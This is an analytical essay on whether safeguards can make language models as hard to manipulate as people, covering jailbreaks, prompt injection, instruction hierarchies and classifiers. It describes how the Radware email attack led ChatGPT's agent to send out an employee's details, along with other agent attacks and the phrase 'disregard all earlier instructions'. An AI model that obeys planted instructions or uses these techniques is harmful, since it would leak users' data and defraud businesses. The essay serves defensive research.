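# Can better safeguards make language models as hard to manipulate as people?

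## What it means to manipulate a person or a language model

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text, and companies now build them into chatbots, customer-service lines and office assistants. Because these models take instructions in ordinary language, anyone who can send text to one can try to manipulate it, much as a swindler might try to manipulate a clerk. Security researchers disagree about whether better safeguards can make models as hard to manipulate as people, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

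In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and fries, then tells the worker to disregard all earlier instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, but a language model in the same job might comply, and they conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people". They also describe a man who, in the 1990s and 2000s, phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and over a long call persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Restaurant staff who would refuse a blunt demand from a stranger gave way to a patient liar who claimed authority, so any comparison between people and models depends a great deal on the kind of attack.

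### Who speaks, and who is harmed

Manipulation here means using words or presentation to get a person or a model to act against their instructions or the interests of those they serve. Manipulation by presentation includes dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to steer users into choices against their own interest, but most of the dispute is about words.

Social engineering is the manipulation of people, through impersonation, false trust or pressure, into giving access, money or information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists several definitions. The narrow ones cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the broad ones add unauthorised access and fraud. The attacker deals with the victim directly, and the victim or the victim's employer bears the loss. The attacker usually uses a pretext, a false story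 about who is asking and why, to make a harmful request look legitimate. A customer can do the same to a model that serves the public, and the business that runs the model then bears the loss, as with the drive-through order.

In a jailbreak, a model's own user tries to get it to do something that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's primary user. A successful jailbreak gives the user what he wanted and mostly harms people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a fraud that the model helped to plan. The nearest human case is a customer who lies to a pharmacist about what a drug is for. Most jailbreaks work on only some requests, but a universal jailbreak works on nearly all the forbidden requests in a field, which makes it far more useful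 to an attacker.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed. The danger grows with agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as reading mail, browsing and paying. In a post on its Atlas browser, OpenAI lists some places where an agent can encounter hostile text, including attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and forums. It also lists some actions the agent could then take, such as sending money or deleting files in the cloud.

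Injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV telling the model to approve it. Nothing inside the model marks the recruiter's sentence as a command and the candidate's as data.

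The closest human parallel is phishing, which uses messages that look authentic but are bogus, according to one of the definitions NIST lists. A case that Bruce Schneier discussed on his blog, Schneier on Security, in November 2026 fits especially well. Attackers sent luxury hotels a fake booking request, used it to get into a reservations inbox, copied the genuine refund requests they found there and got fraudulent ones approved. Telling staff not to click on links would have been useless, because their job, like an email agent's, was to answer mail from strangers.

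Writers do not consistently distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Schneier and Raghavan use the term for both. NIST calls prompt injection "direct" when users try to override the instructions of the application they are using, and "indirect" when a third party plants the text. Here, "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind. Because usage varies, a success rate for "prompt injection" may describe users attacking a model or outsiders attacking its users.

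### The 2025 email attack on ChatGPT

An attack from 2025 shows how far prompt injection has come to resemble social engineering. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent reads many sources and writes a report, and users can connect it to their Gmail inbox. Researchers at the security company Radware wrote an email that looked like an ordinary, friendly office follow-up about a restructuring, with a few action items. One item was a request for the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to what looked like a compliance system but belonged to the attacker. When the user asked for research into the day's mail, the agent read the message, collected the details and sent them out without asking the user first.

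OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces much of this email, credits it to outside researchers and reports that it worked 50% of the time in testing with one user prompt. The researchers' own summary for business readers, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), gives "roughly half the time" as the result for a plain version of the attack and says a more urgent, official-looking version did considerably better. Radware's longer technical account claims 100% in repeated tests for the final version. Neither company says how many runs it made. The 50% is best treated as OpenAI's result for one email and one user request, on a product that has since changed. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

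How the attack developed is more informative than the rate. In their first attempts, Radware's researchers simply told the agent to send personal data to an outside address, and it refused. It also refused when they claimed that a user had requested the transfer. They made progress only after many revisions. The final email claimed authority, gave a routine-sounding business purpose and warned of what would go wrong if the task was not done. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) includes authority and urgency among the psychological principles behind social engineering of people.

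OpenAI describes the same change across the field. Early injections could be a bare command in a Wikipedia article, and models without training against such commands often followed them. As models got better at ignoring bare commands, attackers started writing messages that made the harmful step look like part of the job. A filter that scans for suspicious strings finds little in such a message. It would have to detect a lie, often without the background knowledge to do so.

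Manipulating a language model can also resemble manipulating a person when the attack doesn't rely on planted commands. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a security vendor's test in which an email agent fell for ordinary phishing. The article's summary calls agents "as naive as people", which is a milder judgment than Schneier and Raghavan's, but a single vendor's test can't settle which is right.

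Manipulating a language model differs in some ways from manipulating a person. Radware's attackers could hide instructions in the email's formatting, where the agent would read them but the employee would not see them. The hidden text could not fool the employee, but he could not catch it on the agent's behalf either. The final version of the attack also succeeded partly because of a technical workaround, disguised in the email as a security precaution, that a con artist would not have needed to deceive a human clerk. Daniel Rapp of the email-security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that an assistant with access to an inbox can act on a message the instant it arrives, and that it may carry out literally a payment request that would make a person hesitate.

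### Safeguards and how researchers score them

Developers have three kinds of safeguard. Safety training changes the model itself to make it refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions. A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. A system-level defence is a limit outside the model, such as a permission, a spending cap or a required confirmation, that still applies even when an attacker has deceived the model.

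OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists all these safeguards, calling them model training, monitoring and security protections. They fail in different ways. Strict training or a strict classifier causes over-refusal, where the system refuses legitimate requests because they resemble attacks. A classifier that is a language model may miss the same attacks as the model it guards, which NIST calls correlated failure. In the email case, Radware's researchers found it relatively easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but took longer to get the agent to carry out the suspicious action. They attributed some of their failed attempts to restrictions on the web addresses the agent could open.

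The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. Each rate applies to a particular set of attacks on a particular surface, meaning the setting in which an agent works and can be attacked, such as a browser, a code editor or a desktop. The same model can resist attacks well on one surface and badly on another.

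Attackers can also try again. Success within k attempts is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 50% success rate has an 88% chance of working at least once in three attempts, and one with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance in a hundred attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attack always works on a model in half of the scenarios and never works in the other half. Its success rate is 50% for a single attempt and still 50% within a hundred attempts. Calculating either rate from the other requires knowing how failures cluster, so a fair comparison between two models needs the same number of attempts, k.

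Persistence is also different from skill. An adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the defence, as Radware's team did as its attempts kept failing. If OpenAI had tested the agent only on the team's first emails, it would have recorded no successful attacks on an agent that later leaked data every time. NIST warns more generally that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can achieve.

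Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all safeguards are in place. It is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from each success, so even a perfect measurement of the success rate would leave out the damage. Safety training and classifiers mainly lower the success rate, while a spending cap mainly limits the loss from each success.

### Three meanings of closing the gap

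People who ask whether safeguards can "close the gap" between models and humans may want to know whether models can become as hard to deceive as humans, whether deceiving a model can be made no more harmful than deceiving a human, or whether the risk can be eliminated. A developer could achieve one of these without the others.

A language model is as hard to manipulate as a person if it is fooled no more often in the same test. Judging this requires a human baseline, the rate at which people are deceived in the test given to models. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's aim, also set in human terms, that users should be able to trust its agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". OpenAI also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, though it adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. The result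 of any comparison depends on the test. People can't be fooled by text that only a machine can see, but a long telephone call from a false policeman might fool them more often than it fools models. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* notes that existing agent benchmarks mostly check for harmful or injected instructions and seldom for manipulation through natural dialogue.

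Equal harm compares the losses that manipulation causes. For example, if an office worker falls for 10% of fraudulent messages and an agent for 5%, the agent is harder to manipulate. But if the agent handles ten times as many such messages, and each successful fraud costs the same, it still causes five times the loss. Losses can also spread because a trick that works on one copy of a model may well work on every copy, whereas a con artist has to deceive each cashier separately. A model that is easier to deceive can still cause less harm if its authority is limited. One that believes every false story but can refund at most five dollars may cost a restaurant less than a shrewd manager with the key to the safe. Firms already put similar limits on human customer-service staff.

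Removing the risk means that manipulation no longer works, or that it can do no harm. David C applies this standard when he writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" and will stay a residual risk for organisations to manage. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI holds much the same view and expects some attacks on such browsers to persist. People have never met this standard either, as the fast-food managers and the hotel clerks show. A proof that some injection will always get through would therefore not show whether models are easier to fool than people. Even a model that was harder to fool than people could still be too dangerous to trust with a company's bank account.

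## The case that better safeguards will close the gap

The optimists' case starts from a March 2026 post in which OpenAI forecast that a maximally intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a human agent. OpenAI set no date, did not define maximal intelligence and conceded that this is "not always feasible or cost-effective". Most of the post advises developers to limit what a deceived agent can do, so the company is not yet relying on the forecast.

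Early models may have obeyed planted commands because their training had not prepared them for hostile text. If so, developers can supply the missing training. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to steal data through ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its account of Claude Opus 4.5 that it is aiming for agents that can do high-value work "without significant prompt injection risk", though it also calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

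### How a model learns to resist attacks

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by having another model attack it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for such attacks and keeps separate from the models it releases. OpenAI first builds simulated tasks and decides, for each one, what the attacker can alter and what counts as a successful attack. The attacker might control the body of an email, a banner on a web page, part of a file or the output of a tool.

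The attacking model then writes hostile text and tests it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how an earlier attacking model did this against the company's browser agent. A simulator ran the agent on the text and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker used to revise the text. It could repeat this several times before settling on a final version. One attack it found was an email that got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

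Next, the target model, or defender, encounters the attack while working on a task. In the GPT-Red training, defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The defender has to complete the task as well because it could otherwise resist every injection by giving up whenever it saw an odd sentence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), an academic version of the method, likewise requires the model to behave normally when no injection is present.

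The attacker is also rewarded whenever it causes a valid failure, and both sides train at the same time. Once the defenders learn to ignore a trick, the attacker no longer earns a reward for it and has to find another. *CoER* (2026) trains the defender against past attackers as well as the current one, presumably so that it stays resistant to old tricks. After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

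This practice helps only if the simulated attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI has some evidence that they do. It had GPT-Red develop attacks on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them on the live agent. The attacks got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

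### Teaching a model whose instructions count

To reward a model for handling conflicting instructions correctly, a developer has to decide which instruction the model should follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. They proposed ranking text by its source, with the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then anything from a third party. OpenAI later split the top rank in two, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. System messages can carry safety policies, and "tool" covers whatever the model fetches, such as a web page.

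Wallace and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of examples. When the instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if a single trusted source had made the whole request. When a low-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, they generally trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the low-ranking instruction.

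Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each rank of instructions narrows the model's choice of responses. If a rank's instructions would leave no possible response, the model ignores them. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells a model acting as a maths tutor to help without giving away the answer, and a pupil who asks for just the answer. No reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the pupil's request. It could follow a request for help in Spanish, because that is compatible with the developer's instructions.

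Read literally, the rule would allow the 2025 email attack on ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the inbox, and a planted message contains an instruction to submit an employee's address to a compliance system. A single response can do both, so the rule allows it. To refuse, the model has to infer that the user would not want the extra step, which it can't do from the ranking alone. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that every instruction in a web page or tool result was illegitimate. That assumption is too strict for an agent whose user has told it to deal with the action items in his email.

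Training a model to follow the hierarchy can also go wrong. The model may break a rule because the task was too hard, and a language model acting as judge may grade the answer wrongly. A model can also score well by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore used easy tasks and checked the replies to each with a short program. They also added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. The model's average helpfulness score was 0.77 when training included those requests and 0.61 when it did not. The full training still made the model slightly worse on chat questions, where it won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71% before.

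The hierarchy also depends on correct labels. Training teaches a model to give more weight to text with a privileged label, so a stranger's text gets that extra weight if it ends up with the developer's label, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out. The published methods are also fairly coarse. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier method trained more than three or four ranks or took the severity of a violation into account during training.

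### Classifiers trained from written rules

A classifier can catch some of what safety training misses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system for blocking universal jailbreaks. The name refers to a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate synthetic examples and trains the classifiers on them.

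In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. Anthropic says this version raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. Because the classifiers checked the two sides separately, attackers could disguise a conversation so that neither the request nor the reply looked harmful alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest published version. The team replaced the two separate checks with a classifier that reads each reply together with the request. Testers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt, but the classifier needed 50% more computing than the two checks. To reduce the computing needed, the team put a check that uses very little of it in front of the classifier.

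That check is a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, at every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for a constant, while σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the team averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole conversation flagged. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

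When the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with almost equal weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers do. This partly answers NIST's worry that a guard may miss the same attacks as the model it guards.

Anthropic says the new system needs about 1% extra computing. In a month's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison is generous, since the refusal rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050% when Cunningham and colleagues compared the new system with their own implementation of the old design. The saving in computing is much larger on either comparison.

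In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts working outside the company's bounty programme did find some for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defences are "perfectly robust".

The results for constitutional classifiers also concern one kind of manipulation, by users who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can often recognise them from the conversation. Sending an employee's address to a compliance system is harmful only if the system belongs to an attacker, and the text may not reveal that. Anthropic uses other classifiers to scan web content for injections, including hidden text, doctored images and deceptive page elements. But OpenAI says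 filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, so the success of constitutional classifiers is weaker evidence about injection than about jailbreaks.

Stacking safeguards can still cause false alarms. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a combination of trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as more robust than its predecessor to both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and as better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. If that is right, developers can make a model harder to manipulate without making it refuse more, even if the checks around it still disrupt some legitimate work.

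### What models have that people lack

Optimists can point to several advantages that no training course could give a human clerk, the most obvious being practice. A cashier may meet a handful of serious swindlers in a working life, while a model can face more attacks in training than any person could. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. However, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on more attacks produced a weaker defence, apparently in part because many of the attacks repeated one trick.

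A developer can take what one copy of a model learns and give it to every other copy. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks on Atlas, the company retrained the agent and sent the new version to all users. A restaurant chain that learns of a new telephone fraud has to warn each manager, hope that they remember, and repeat the warning for every new hire. Until the update arrives, however, every copy of the model has the same flaw, whereas some managers would hang up on the caller even without a warning.

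Models also don't get tired or frightened, though this probably helps less than it seems to. The fast-food managers gave way during a long call from a man they believed was a police officer, and a model has no job to lose and no fear of arrest. But Radware's final email claimed authority and warned of consequences, and it worked. Anthropic trains Claude against injections "designed to appear authoritative or urgent", which would be pointless if only frightened people responded to such wording. Long conversations may also weaken a model's resistance. OpenAI reported that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor "across longer trajectories", meaning over long runs of work or conversation.

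The last advantage is better reasoning about who is asking. OpenAI published an example in which two of its models received the same tool result, containing text written to look like the model's own thoughts. GPT-5.1 followed the instructions in that text, while GPT-5.6 ignored them after its reasoning described them as "weird". A model that reasons better should detect more of the inconsistencies in lies, but some lies contain none. A clerk who doubts an email can phone the supposed sender, but an agent may have only the email to go on.

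OpenAI also claims an advantage over attackers because its developers can see inside their models, know how the defences work and have a great deal of computing power. Their automated attacker can read the target model's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. This should help the company find many attacks before outsiders do. Its lead may not grow, however, since outsiders can also use better models to write attacks.

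### From "trainable" to "as good as people"

The optimists' best-supported premise is that training makes models harder to manipulate. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini before and after hierarchy training. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version.

This result gives less support to OpenAI's forecast, which ties resistance to intelligence. The two versions of GPT-5 Mini did about equally well on science and mathematics tests, so the improvement came from training rather than greater intelligence. OpenAI says that models have become less vulnerable to simple planted commands as they have become smarter. But newer models have usually had more safety training too, so comparing successive releases can't separate the two causes. A better test would compare models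 of different ability that had received the same safety training.

The case also depends on resistance carrying over to attacks the model was not trained on, and the evidence for this is mixed. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data, and their model still became better at resisting them. Guo and colleagues likewise found improvements on tests unlike the training tasks. However, when they froze the trained model and kept training an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. Adding a second model to check the outputs slowed this increase.

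Developers can reply that they intend to keep retraining their models. OpenAI hopes for a "flywheel", in which today's models make tomorrow's more robust. It is reasonable to hope, but not certain, that continual retraining will keep ahead of outside attackers. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), in which one model plays both attacker and defender, offers a theoretical guarantee of safety, but only if the contest reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. OpenAI doesn't seem to have reached one yet. As it scaled up its own training of this kind, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models, though further training also helped against those.

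It is also uncertain whether automated attackers are as inventive as people. Anthropic wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. OpenAI later reported that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of an earlier contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but the wide margin suggests that automated attackers have at least caught up with people at planting instructions.

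Training may be harder to extend to manipulation that is difficult to score. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but Guo and colleagues excluded jailbreaks from their training set because a program couldn't grade them objectively. They suspect that without such grading, a large contest between attacker and defender could drift from its real goal. Ordinary fraud is somewhere in between. A developer who invents a customer for a training exercise knows whether the customer is lying about a lost refund, but still has to make the lie realistic and avoid teaching the model to distrust honest customers.

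Strong protection need not stay expensive, since Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper in about a year. But OpenAI's qualification about cost also deserves some weight, because a forecast about the most intelligent possible model is weak evidence about the small, cheap one a restaurant might buy for its drive-through.

Finally, none of these experiments measures how models compare with people, because the people in them are only attackers. After a fall from 36.2% to 11.7%, a model could still be easier to fool than a person, or it could have been harder to fool even before the fall. Showing that training can make models as hard to manipulate as people would require trying the same attacks on both.

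## The case that the risk will persist

Most sceptics accept that training makes models harder to fool. They doubt that it can make a model safe to leave unsupervised with strangers, and some doubt that it can make one as hard to manipulate as an ordinary employee. Schneier and Raghavan gave the fullest version of this view in their January 2026 essay with the drive-through example. Much of the essay is about why the worker refuses to open the cash drawer.

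### What protects the fast-food worker

People judge tone and motive from very little information, and they are instinctively more careful about anything they can't undo. They also remember who has helped or cheated them. Their employers add procedures, approvals and a manager who can deal with strange requests. When something feels off, people tend to stop and think again, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex.

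They argue that a language model lacks most of this. It doesn't learn defences from repeated dealings with people. Its developers have trained it to answer rather than express ignorance, and to please the user, so it decides for itself where a worker would ask the boss. It may be unable to tell whether it is serving a real restaurant or answering a hypothetical question about one. They mention a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request they say a human worker would just have laughed at.

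This argument is more persuasive about the drive-through than about fraud in general. Schneier and Raghavan think a thief who turned up with a camera crew, or dressed as a bank manager, would have little chance of getting the cash. But they give no figures, and they concede that people are fooled "all the time". Frauds that work on people are often slow. In a "pig-butchering" scam, the swindler builds trust online long before asking for money, so the victim's social memory makes him easier to fool, because he remembers the swindler as a friend. Workplace procedures may still protect him, but they are not part of human nature. An employer can give an agent an approval procedure and a manager to consult, much as it does a cashier.

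Schneier and Raghavan write that scientists do not know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from poor training. They describe overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and the missing interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency, so developers could presumably improve on both. Yet the same essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", which is a stronger claim than that uncertainty supports. The best candidate for an inherent flaw is that a model receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

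### One channel for commands and data

Schneier had already illustrated this argument with the telephone network in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024). In the 1960s, he recalls, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but people could always find another trick because the network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. The problem ended only after AT&T redesigned its switches and a standard called SS7 moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier argues that developers can't make the same separation in a language model, because the model's usefulness depends on letting its input change what it does.

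David C of the National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types code into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from whatever text it is given. Developers can add a distinction between instructions and data by training the model to favour its instructions or by marking some text as data, but the underlying technology doesn't make that distinction itself.

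David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he believes they can only limit how often a language model gets confused and how much damage follows.

He writes that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. His history of SQL injection also shows that a complete remedy is not enough if few people use it. The attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to the safer defaults that have made the attacks rare.

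An obvious objection to the single-channel argument is that people also receive commands and information through the same senses. A cashier hears her manager and her customers with the same ears, and has to judge whose words count by who is speaking, where they are standing and whether the request makes sense. A shared channel therefore can't by itself explain why a model obeys when a cashier refuses. Sceptics also need to show that models are worse at working out where words come from.

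There is some evidence that models do this badly. Developers put tags around blocks of text to mark their role, such as user or tool. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses a study which found that models learn to recognise each role by its typical writing style as well as its tags. If so, a stranger may be able to gain a role's authority by imitating its style. A cashier is harder to fool this way because they can see that a customer who talks like the manager is standing on the customers' side of the counter. However, the false policeman succeeded over the telephone with only his voice and his story.

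The study predicts that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve "genuine role perception". MIT Technology Review went further, writing that no amount of training will fully solve the problem, according to an extract in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*. The study's prediction is conditional, however, and better training might be one way to meet the condition.

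The instruction hierarchy trains models to rank text by its source, which is an attempt at something like role perception. A well-trained model should go by the label on the text, not by what the text claims about itself. Raghavan and Schneier are therefore too quick to dismiss the hierarchy in a line of *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), which says that attackers will simply claim priority. But if models also judge the source by style, as the role study found, the labels are less reliable than the hierarchy requires.

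Much manipulation would still be possible even if models separated commands from data perfectly. SS7 stopped people from whistling tones to get free calls, but it did not stop callers from pretending to be police officers, because they were using the voice channel as intended. Similarly, an agent that never mistook data for a command could still approve a refund for a customer who had invented his complaint. Receiving commands and data through a single channel helps explain why models obey planted commands that no clerk would take seriously. It explains much less about why models believe lies, since people believe them too.

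The argument also does not show that every future model must have the flaw. Schneier himself wrote in 2024 that "someday" a researcher would work out how to separate the two paths.

### An endless supply of attacks

Another argument is that defenders can never block every attack because there are too many possible ones. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeros. A filter that caught 99% of those prompts would still miss a one followed by 999,998 zeros.

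Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, concludes in a published proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get the model to disregard them. According to EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, the proof builds on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that there are limits to what anyone can prove within a system built on a finite number of rules. Vassilev treats a model's guardrails as such a system. If a developer adds a rule to block one such prompt, the guardrails are still a finite set, so the same conclusion applies.

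Both arguments show that there are attacks left to find, but not how hard it is to find one. Most of Schulhoff's possible prompts must be gibberish that no attacker would try. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker c, and a share q of his attempts succeed, independently of one another. On average he will spend

c / q

to find an attack that works, however many prompts are possible. A defender can therefore make attacks unprofitable without making them impossible. Vassilev accepts this. His proof gives attackers no method, and he told Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) that defenders should aim for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Banks also have a finite set of rules against fraud, and they stay in business even though some frauds get through.

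Schulhoff doubts that today's guardrails hinder attackers enough to matter. He writes that in live contests, guardrails slowed attackers down a bit but did not deter them. That may overstate the problem, because contestants are there to break the guardrail, whereas a thief can look for an easier victim.

### The attacker who moves second

A developer must choose a defence before releasing it, and attackers can then study it. Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested a number of published defences and found that they often failed against adaptive attackers. Schulhoff sells security testing and courses, so he benefits if companies worry about attacks, but his co-authors' employers would presumably have preferred the defences to work.

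He says that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". A programmer who fixes a bug in ordinary code can be almost sure it is gone, but he says someone who trains a model to resist an attack can be almost sure the problem is still there.

But the defender does not always have to wait for the attacker. OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had found strategies against the Atlas browser agent that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so a company that logs its agent's failed actions may detect the attack while it is still being prepared. The attacker also gains less from moving second if the developer updates the defence quickly, because a flaw repaired in a week is far less useful than one that lasts a year.

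Fraudsters also study the rules that banks and shops use, and staff may not get new training for months. But a person can change his defences during an attack. A reader replied to Schulhoff that someone who has resisted perhaps three attempts will realise what is happening and become harder to fool. An agent that handles each attempt in a fresh session won't do that unless its developer has built a way to connect the attempts.

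### One message for every copy

Raghavan and Schneier make a similar point about memory, writing that models retain nothing from earlier compromises because each run "starts fresh and is equally vulnerable". They are discussing poisoned training data, but the point matters at least as much for fraud. An attacker can get access to the product his victims use, practise on it until a message works, and then send that message to all of them. Radware's researchers revised their email many times before ChatGPT's agent leaked the data. A swindler who phoned the same clerk that often would soon have had no chance of fooling him.

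Shared weaknesses can make fraud much more profitable. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and each success brings in $500. If every person has different weaknesses, the attacker has to start again with each one, and the fraud loses money once fewer than one attempt in 500 works. Now suppose 1,000 customers use identical agents that all fall for the same message. The attacker has to find that message only once and can then collect $500,000, less $1,000 for sending it out. To make this fraud unprofitable, the developer has to keep the attacker's success rate during the search below about one in 499,000. In this example, an agent would have to be roughly a thousand times harder to fool than a person to deter the attacker equally well.

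The example exaggerates the difference between people and agents. People share weaknesses, which is why a single phishing email can catch many of them. Agents built on the same model differ in their instructions, tools and user requests, and may respond differently to the same text. OpenAI found that an email based on Radware's worked only half the time, even with a single user prompt. A repair also reaches every copy, so the damage depends on how many victims the attacker can reach before the developer notices.

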